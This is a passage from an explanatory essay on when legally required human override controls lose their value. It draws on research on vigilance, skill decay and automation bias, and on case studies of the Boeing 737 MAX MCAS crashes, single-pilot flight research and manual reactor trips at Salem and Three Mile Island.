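# When legally required human override controls stop serving a purpose

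## What override controls are and how they lose their use

An override control is anything that lets a person stop an automated system, take it over or overrule its output. Examples include the red button beside an escalator and the steering wheel of a car that can keep its own lane. Laws and technical standards require override controls in many settings, from aircraft and nuclear reactors to trading software and AI systems. The requirement is based on the expectation that a person will notice when the machine goes wrong and correct it.

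Operators become less prepared to use an override control as the system becomes more reliable. Daily failures keep them alert and in practice, but one failure in ten years does not. The control may then meet every legal requirement and protect nobody. A control can also go unused for years and then save lives, so disuse alone doesn't show whether it still serves a purpose.

### Three kinds of control

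A stop control, such as the stop button on an escalator, only halts the system. The person pressing it needs to know only that something is wrong and that stopping is safer than continuing. A stopped escalator is safe, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent way to stop.

A takeover control lets a person do the task instead of the system. For example, a driver takes over from a lane-keeping system by turning the steering wheel against it. Taking over demands far more than pressing a button, because the driver must be able to steer immediately from whatever position the system has left the car in.

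Review power is a person's authority to reject or change an automated decision before or after it takes effect. For example, a bank employee has review power if they can approve a loan that the scoring software refused. To use that power, the employee needs information about the applicant, time to read it, and enough standing in the bank to disagree with the software without being penalized.

The law requires override controls for several reasons. No designer foresees every fault, and a person can sometimes improvise where a program cannot. A named person can also answer for a decision afterwards. Another reason is public confidence. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. This last reason is somewhat suspect because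 a control can keep reassuring the public long after it has stopped protecting anyone, and an inspector can confirm that a button exists much more easily than that someone would press it at the right moment.

### Dormant and vestigial controls

A dormant control is one that people rarely use but that would still work when needed. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire, but they are worth having because fires still happen, an ordinary person can work an extinguisher, and the contents still smother flames. A vestigial control is still present, and often still required, but no longer gives useful protection.

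How often people use a control does not show whether it still serves a purpose. A clerk who signs off every automated decision without reading it uses the power to review hundreds of times a day, but that power may have no more effect than a disconnected switch.

A control can lose its purpose because the need for it disappears. If a machine's guard now cuts the power whenever someone opens it, the stop button beside the guard has little use. In other cases, the control is still needed and still works, but the operator can no longer use it well and misses the failure, picks the wrong response or acts too late. Sometimes the operator responds correctly but can't change the outcome, because the button no longer controls the part that matters or because a reviewer can cancel a payment only after the money has gone.

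The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A control that nobody needs could be removed, and an engineer could repair a broken link between the control and the machine. Loss of human ability is harder to deal with, because inspecting the hardware won't detect it and removing the control would leave the original danger in place. Psychologists have studied this loss for about eighty years, mostly as vigilance decrement, skill decay and automation bias.

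### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events during long monitoring. Researchers began studying it systematically during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching for submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they sat at their screens, despite long training and obvious motivation, and the Royal Air Force asked for research. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of work on monitoring, a researcher named Mackworth then had people watch a simulated radar display, known as the Clock Test, for two hours. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

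A ten percent decline is modest, but Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, made the much stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. In some later experiments with complicated displays of 6 to 36 signal sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people still missed many signals.

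The rarity of failures probably matters more for override controls than the length of the operator's shift. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals less accurately when signals are rarer, and that people who first trained on frequent signals later did better than those who trained on rare ones, however often signals appeared in the later test. Much of the decline in detection during a watch seems to come from observers' growing reluctance to report a signal, more than from any change in their senses, perhaps because they have learned how seldom signals come. This reluctance is reasonable when a machine is reliable, but it makes the observer slower to believe that a failure has occurred.

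### Forgetting how to do the task

Skill decay is the loss of ability to do a task by hand after automation has taken it over. The founding experiment tested the effect of a long break rather than automation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, kept them away from it for four months and tested them again. According to Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, one group had five training trials and the other had ten. Both groups forgot a substantial part of the procedures, which are the sequences of separate steps a pilot has to remember. Any decline in their handling of the aircraft was too small to matter in operation. Emergency procedures were among those they forgot most, and the group with more training still performed better after the break.

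*The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* suggests that people retain the manual part of a skill but lose the part they would need in an emergency. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people who don't use a skill typically lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

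*Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review for NASA's crewed space programme, summarised earlier work in which performance dropped most on the first attempt after a break. Gawron quotes the same two reviewers as saying that people then relearn quickly, typically in fewer than half the original number of trials. But an operator who has to take over in an emergency is usually making a first attempt after a break, when the drop is largest.

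Operators of automated systems sit beside the machine and could, in principle, follow its work closely enough to stay sharp. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines how far this holds, using tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were largely intact, even among those who seldom practised. But when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the planned route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. In another test, they gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and disabled the warning. Twelve followed it until they had strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit read correctly.

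Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the navigation test also made more errors. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that following along mentally may preserve skill, which is plausible but hard to establish with 16 people. *Flying the Needles* (2016), based on manual instrument approaches by 126 airline pilots, reports that automation also erodes fine-motor flying skills.

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI in diagnosis. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopy from that review, doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent of examinations after AI came into routine use. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since other things may have changed between the two periods. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and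 deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of an AI detection aid and found no significant loss of skill once the aid was gone. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the aid and in 27.2 percent afterwards. These doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, and the AI only pointed to things on the screen. Skill decay looks far from inevitable under those conditions, but a person who only watches a machine do the whole job gets much less practice.

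### Trusting the machine over the gauges

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

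The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times out of six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these results as 41 percent of unprompted events missed with the aid, 3 percent missed without it, and about 65 percent of wrong prompts followed.

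The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it, putting its reliability at about 82 percent when it was really 94 percent. So warning people that a machine makes mistakes may do little good. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. Aviation Today describes simulated airline flights in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The same pilots said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

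Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Automation bias is therefore a poor argument against automation, but it is a good reason not to treat the person and the machine as two independent checks. If the person mostly looks where the machine points, the person's errors will cluster on the occasions when the machine errs, which are the only occasions when an override control can be useful.

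### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge described most of this in a short 1983 paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. That leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

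An operator who watches the computer cannot check its decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how it can tell the good ones from the bad. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Making operators keep a written log helps less than one would hope, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

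Taking over is harder still, because it requires a mental picture of the plant's current state as well as manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves, both of which fade without use. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator called in by an alarm has had no chance to do so. Something has also already gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though automation has left them with less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them manually, which their successors would lack. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

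Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and whether the process can be stopped safely. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Manual shutdown can work if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. Where a person must stay in reserve, she recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator.

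Bainbridge's argument rested mostly on reasoning, with few measurements, and later experiments correct it in places. Manual control skills have held up better than she feared, while memory for procedures and fault diagnosis look about as fragile as she supposed. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Employers can pay for practice, and Bainbridge agreed that this helps up to a point. A simulator can teach general strategies and give experience of rare events, but no instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Her argument allows that the person in reserve can be useful, but it implies that keeping them useful costs money, and that the cost per rescue rises as rescues become rarer.

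### The yearly value of a control

Whether a control is still worth having is partly a matter of arithmetic. Its value over a year is

V = D × p × H − W × h − C

where

- D is the number of demands in the year, a demand being an occasion on which the system fails and a correct human intervention would prevent harm;
- p is the chance that the intervention succeeds;
- H is the harm that a successful intervention prevents;
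- W is the number of wrong activations, in which someone uses the control when leaving the system alone would have been better;
- h is the average harm of a wrong activation;
- C is the yearly cost of the control, including equipment, staff and training.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) presents the closest published test to the formula above, one for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. For each option, the test weighs the chances of a miss and a false alarm against the probability of a failure, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones. The formula above applies the same expected-value reasoning to a control that already exists.

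For an override to succeed, the person has to notice the failure, decide correctly what to do, and act in time, and the control has to work. The chance of success, p, is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each probability is 90 percent, p is only about 66 percent. Vigilance decrement lowers the first probability, automation bias lowers the first two, skill decay lowers the second and third, and a disconnected button affects the fourth.

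The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula works. A system produces 100 demands a year. The operator notices 90 percent of them, decides correctly in half of those cases, and acts in time in 40 percent of the cases decided correctly. The control itself works 95 percent of the time. Then p = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.171, so the control prevents about 17 failures a year. Operators also activate it wrongly 200 times a year, and each wrong activation does 5 percent as much harm as a failure, for a total equal to 10 failures. Leaving cost aside, the net benefit is equivalent to preventing about 7 failures a year.

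The manufacturer then improves the system, and demands fall to 10 a year. If nothing else changes, the control prevents 1.7 failures a year but still does harm equivalent to 10, for a net harm of about 8 failures a year. This happens without anyone becoming less competent or any part breaking. With these numbers, the control does more harm than good once demands fall below about 58 a year.

| Invented case | Demands | p | Wrong activations | Failures prevented, net |
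|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 0.171 | 200 | +7.1 |
| Improved system | 10 | 0.171 | 200 | −8.3 |
| Improved system, every intervention succeeds | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Improved system, fewer wrong activations | 10 | 0.171 | 20 | +0.7 |

In the third row, where demands are down to 10, even an operator who never fails, with a control that never breaks, only makes up for the harm of the wrong activations. Better emergency training therefore cannot give this control a net benefit. Fewer needless interventions can, as the fourth row shows, and operators may interfere less as they come to trust the system more. But the same trust is likely to lower p, because people notice rare failures less often and get less practice at dealing with them. The assumption that nothing else changes therefore leaves out one effect that could help the control and another that would probably weaken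 it. Only measurement can settle which effect is larger, and that is hard when failures are rare.

The example also holds H fixed, but in practice H may rise because engineers tend to remove the common, minor faults first. If each of the 10 remaining failures did ten times the harm of the old ones, while a wrong activation did no more harm than before, the control would again be worth about 7 of the original failures a year. Similarly, a fire extinguisher is worth having because it can prevent a great deal of harm, even though it is rarely needed.

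## Aircraft: autopilot disconnects and the Boeing 737 MAX trim switches

Pilots use one override control on almost every airline flight. They land most airliners by hand, and to do so they press a button that switches off the autopilot, which steers the aircraft for most of the journey. Section 25.1329 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification rules, reproduced in the agency's *Flight guidance system* (2022), requires this button on each pilot's control wheel. The thrust levers must have a similar disconnect for the system that sets engine power, and pilots must be able to reach both while flying by hand. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot stayed on after a pilot pressed the button. The rule was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the government's online edition of the regulations.

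Pilots use the autopilot disconnect button regularly, so they can find it without thinking and would soon notice if it broke. Controls for rarer failures are not used regularly, and the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved controls of that kind.

Section 25.672 of the Code of Federal Regulations (FAA, 2022) covers automatic systems that an aircraft needs in order to handle as the regulations require. It requires a clear warning of any failure that could become dangerous if the pilot did not know about it. Pilots must then be able to start countering the failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength", either by switching off the faulty system or by moving the flight controls in the normal direction. The rule does not specify how quickly an ordinary pilot will react, and Boeing took its assumption from FAA guidance.

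### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Once the angle had fallen, MCAS tilted the stabilizer back.

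KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules prohibit pitch controls from becoming lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it.

MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) were retracted, so the autopilot disconnect could not stop it. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots then had four controls to work with.

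| Control | What it does when MCAS misfires | What it leaves the pilots to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raises the nose while MCAS keeps moving the stabilizer | Keep pulling, harder each time |
| Trim switches under the thumb | Stop or reverse the movement, but MCAS can restart after five seconds | Correct again after every restart |
| Two cutout switches | Disconnect the motor from all electric commands | Move the stabilizer back by hand |
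| Manual trim wheel | Moves the stabilizer without the motor | Turn the wheel against the force of the air |

The cutout switches are a stop control and the wheel is a takeover control. The switches are of limited use unless the wheel also works, because setting them to cutout disables the pilots' thumb switches along with MCAS and leaves the stabilizer where MCAS put it. If that is a steep nose-down position, the aircraft is still in danger.

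### The assumed four seconds

Boeing had to rate the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. It chose "major", which covers failures that reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft or add to their workload. According to the NTSB, Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would readily recognize the failure and immediately trim away the extra force on the column. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing assumed they would follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, which ends with the cutout switches and manual trim.

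FAA guidance allowed pilots one second to recognize an emergency and three more to react. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that a joint review of the certification had found no studies to support those figures. The reviewers cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected an emergency. They also criticized a key assessment for assuming that the stabilizer would move at 0.20 degrees per second, when MCAS moved it at 0.27. After four seconds, a pilot would have to undo about 1.1 degrees of movement, rather than the 0.8 degrees implied by the assessment.

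Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing simulated neither effect, because it was testing the response to an MCAS failure regardless of its cause. The simulator pilots therefore had a single clear problem to solve, without the confusing combination of problems that the airline pilots later faced.

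The classification mattered because, as the NTSB explains, the severity of a hazard determines how much protection the design must include. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less severe because it expected pilots to correct it, and the lower rating meant weaker requirements for the system. The override control probably helped make a less reliable machine acceptable. In terms of the earlier formula, Boeing assumed that p, the chance of success, was close to one, and this assumption may also have allowed more demands to occur than a stricter design would have.

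### The crew that saved the aircraft

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as Lion Air 043, and the captain's stick shaker activated at liftoff.

The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. According to KNKT, the aircraft then failed three times to climb properly. Another pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that it was diving. The first officer said the column was "too heavy to hold back". The captain moved the switches to cutout, later turned the electric trim back on, and cut it off again when the nose went down. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the 90-minute flight.

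The crew saved the plane, but not in the way the safety assessment assumed. According to ThePrint, they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem and stop MCAS. That is 55 times the four seconds in the guidance. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a pilot can pull on the column or use the thumb switches long before identifying a fault. But with the flaps up, only the cutout switches stopped MCAS from restarting. The crew also had help from a third pilot, which an airline cannot count on.

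The rescue was barely recorded. The captain reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The company's duty pilot thought it was a routine fault. KNKT considered it a serious incident that should have led to an investigation, but the aircraft took off again the next morning. Anyone using maintenance records to count how often the override control was needed would have missed this case, even though the control had just saved the aircraft. Successful overrides are easily undercounted because the people involved may not realize what they have prevented.

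### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta on 29 October with the same faulty sensor. When the flaps retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to come out again and countered with the thumb switches 11 seconds after the movement began. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

Extending the flaps kept MCAS off for a while, but the pilots could not have known why, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. About ten seconds after he found it, the flaps were fully up again and MCAS restarted.

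KNKT's timeline shows that MCAS activated 21 times over the next five minutes, and the crew countered it each time with the thumb switches. These corrections may have hidden the fault, because Boeing expected pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer from its continuous movement, and the captain kept interrupting that movement.

The captain then asked the first officer to take control without mentioning the constant trimming. KNKT could not determine why. The first officer had been reading the checklist and did not know how much correction the aircraft needed. His corrections were mostly shorter than the captain's, and the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By the end he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. The recording stopped 66 seconds after the captain asked him to take over, and all 189 people on board died.

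The captain's thumb switches worked and he used them well, but they could not end the failure. Nobody used the cutout switches, which could have ended it. Counting the override controls or testing each one's wiring would have revealed no problem with this aircraft's controls, because the weakness was in the crew's understanding of the fault.

### Why the Ethiopian crew could not turn the wheel

In an emergency directive nine days after the crash, the FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 flew under these instructions on 10 March 2019.

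Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by about 2.4 degrees over nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain began to correct the trim but reversed only part of the movement. MCAS activated again, and the captain countered all of the new movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first activation. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them.

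The stabilizer was still in a nose-down position, though MCAS could no longer move it. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and they could not turn the manual wheel to move the stabilizer back. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder picked up two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that someone had switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

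The wheel most likely stuck because of the force of the air on the tail. A pilot who turns the wheel has to move the whole stabilizer against that force, which rises with the square of airspeed, so flying 40 percent faster roughly doubles it. Pulling on the column makes the wheel even harder to turn, because it raises the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer, and the air pressing on them resists the correction. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped while the aircraft was still close to the ground.

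The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* noted that the preliminary accident report did not establish whether speed had jammed the wheel or the crew did not know how to use it. French investigators later argued that the crew had not reduced engine thrust, so the aircraft became too fast to control by hand without extreme difficulty, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. The question also led to simulator and test-rig measurements of column and wheel forces for the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

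Investigators still disagree about the cause of the crash. The Ethiopian bureau blamed MCAS alone, according to Flightradar24. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* describes the NTSB's objection that the crew's response, their handling of thrust and the airline's training also contributed. The NTSB (2023) later published further objections.

Both sides may be partly right. A crew that had reduced thrust early might have been able to turn the trim wheel. But this means the stop control protected the aircraft only if the pilots also managed their speed, while the stick shaker was active and the instruments disagreed. It seems unreasonable for a safety assessment to assume that an average crew would do all this within seconds. Testing the wheel at moderate speed, with the aircraft in trim, would not have revealed the problem.

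### Working out what has gone wrong

The NTSB compared the two MAX crashes with the 2009 loss of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the plane fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the stream of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or find the right procedure.

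A fallback mode is the state an automated system enters when it detects a fault and stops its normal operation. On Air France 447, the fallback mode handed control to the pilots. Their controls worked, and the aircraft would have kept flying if they had held a normal attitude and thrust. The takeover failed because they didn't understand the situation.

The simulator study by Casner and colleagues helps explain why. Its pilots could still fly by hand but struggled to navigate unaided or recognize a failed instrument. None faced an MCAS fault, but the pattern resembles Lion Air 610, where the captain held the aircraft level for minutes without working out what was pushing it down.

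If diagnosis is the weak point, more hand-flying practice will have limited benefit. Pilots would probably benefit more from rehearsing confusing failures and from displays that point to the main fault. The NTSB made a similar argument about displays, noting that one failure in a connected system can set off an alert in every system that depends on it.

### What changed after the crashes

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The board asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for every alert that a failure could set off, and to require the same of the makers of other US-certified airliners. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The next recommendations were to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into the FAA's rules. The last two were to set standards for systems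 that show pilots what to do first and to require their installation.

The recommendation on testing matters most for override controls in general. A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The guidance behind the MAX assessment dated from 1988, so for three decades manufacturers could rely on a pilot's intervention in a safety case without showing how often it would succeed.

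The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), its review of the return to service, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. It allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it limits MCAS so that pilots can always hold the nose up with the column alone. Pilots must now also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

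Most of these changes mean that pilots have to intervene less often, or less quickly and forcefully. The cutout switches and the wheel remain, as they should, because the stabilizer motor can run away for reasons unrelated to MCAS. They are now closer to a dormant control that a crew has time to use. The training should make pilots more likely to use them correctly, but the software changes matter more because they work even if the crew reacts slowly.

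### Flying with one pilot at the controls

In one small class of aircraft, US rules already let manufacturers leave out the takeover control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls* (2025) covers aircraft that automate both flight path and power and give the pilot no primary flight controls. The design must prevent loss of control in likely circumstances whatever the pilot does, and the pilot must still have a quick and safe way to end the flight or change its course. This approach relies far more on the automation and far less on the pilot than the original MCAS assessment did.

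Airliners are a long way from this. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The current debate is about a proposal from manufacturers to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty, and published the results in 2025.

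*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one set of tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich over nine days. Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger became ill and slowly got worse, and the pilot flying alone had to decide when to call the other pilot back. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed, which produced a long list of actions. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call but could not act or join in decisions for 15 minutes, the time allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

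These tests could reveal problems but included too few crews to show how often they would occur. The resting pilots also did not sleep, but waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, knowing that someone would soon fetch them. Other crews took part in a separate experiment on sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator.

The results were mixed. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) found that the lone pilot in the A320 tests was no more than comfortably busy. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. But 80 percent of the crews in that experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. In the A350 tests, one pilot dealing with the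 sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew caught the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

EASA's researchers doubted that one pilot could be as safe as two, partly because they found no device that could detect a pilot falling ill or asleep as reliably as a colleague in the next seat. In an older simulator study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and many cargo flights have none.

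Another difficulty is that two pilots routinely check each other's actions and decisions, and software can do this only for predictable tasks. On Lion Air 043, an extra pilot noticed the dive while the crew was busy with false warnings. A lone pilot would have had nobody else to notice it.

The third problem is the sleeping pilot. Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes after waking, yet many of the pilots in the A350 tests found it hard to keep the returning colleague out of decisions for even 15 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

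Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not test whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. The conclusion is still a reasonable basis for keeping the second pilot, because the proposal's supporters had promised equal safety and had not yet produced the evidence.

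AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA had reached the same view of flights with only one pilot on board, given current cockpit designs. EASA had already moved its target for reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025), and turned to "smart cockpit" technology that would reduce workload and monitor pilots for signs of fatigue or illness. Any such system would need to be tested in ways MCAS was not, with real crews and realistic alarms, and without assuming that someone will react within four seconds.

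## Nuclear reactors: the manual shutdown button

A nuclear reactor, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop almost at once. Operators stop it with the manual trip, a switch in the control room that sends control rods into the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, which dies away within seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip or a scram.

### How a reactor trip works

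In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. Their power passes through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods into the core. The plant's protection system monitors pressures, temperatures and water levels. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, automatic power reductions can handle some disturbances, and the protection system trips the reactor when they are not enough. The operator's switch opens the same breakers.

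US rules have long required this manual route. They adopt an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires that operators be able to manually start the protective actions that the plant starts automatically. The manual route must involve few separate steps and depend on as little equipment as possible.

A trip alone does not make the plant safe. Radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the full-power level, so cooling has to continue long after the chain reaction stops. If the rods fail to go in, the danger is more immediate. The pressure of the cooling water can rise too high and the fuel can be at risk, according to *Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, a review plan of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC warned that in the worst case the pressure could burst the cooling system or distort the emergency cooling valves, and the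 core would melt.

### Salem: the button worked

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Salem Unit 1, a pressurized water reactor in New Jersey. At 20 percent power, the water in a steam generator fell to the level that triggers an automatic shutdown. The protection system signaled the two shutdown breakers to open, but neither did. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an operator shut the reactor down manually about three seconds later.

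It was probably a coincidence that the operators tripped the reactor by hand only three seconds after the automatic trip failed. The investigation afterwards concentrated on why they had done so and did not reveal the failure, so they can hardly have been responding to it.

Three days later the automatic trip failed again, at 12 percent power. *Fission Stories #106* (Lochbaum, 2012) describes an operator who saw the low water level and shut the reactor down about 30 seconds after the failed signal. The rods went in within seconds. Investigators found that parts of the trip breakers had been binding. The NRC found that the company did not re-examine the computer printout from the first event until 26 February, when it realized that the automatic trip had failed that time too. As with Lion Air 043, a successful override had helped to hide the fault.

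The manual switch worked because it had a second way to open the breakers. The automatic signal cut the power to one coil in each breaker, which should have released a mechanism that opened the breaker, but the mechanism stuck. The manual switch cut the power to that coil too, and also energized a second coil that pulled the breaker open another way. If the breakers themselves had jammed shut, the switch would not have worked either, and the operators would have needed another way to cut power to the rods.

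The Salem events are good evidence that a manual trip can save a reactor when its automatic protection fails, but weaker evidence that people can do this reliably. Only the second event gives a realistic reaction time, and that 30-second delay was acceptable because heat builds up slowly at 12 percent power. A failed automatic trip at full power could leave operators much less time to react.

### Three Mile Island: the operators turned down the cooling

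Four years earlier, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators overrode automatic protection that had worked. On 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped, and the reactor tripped automatically about eight seconds later. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Within a few minutes the operators had stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the rest of the system.

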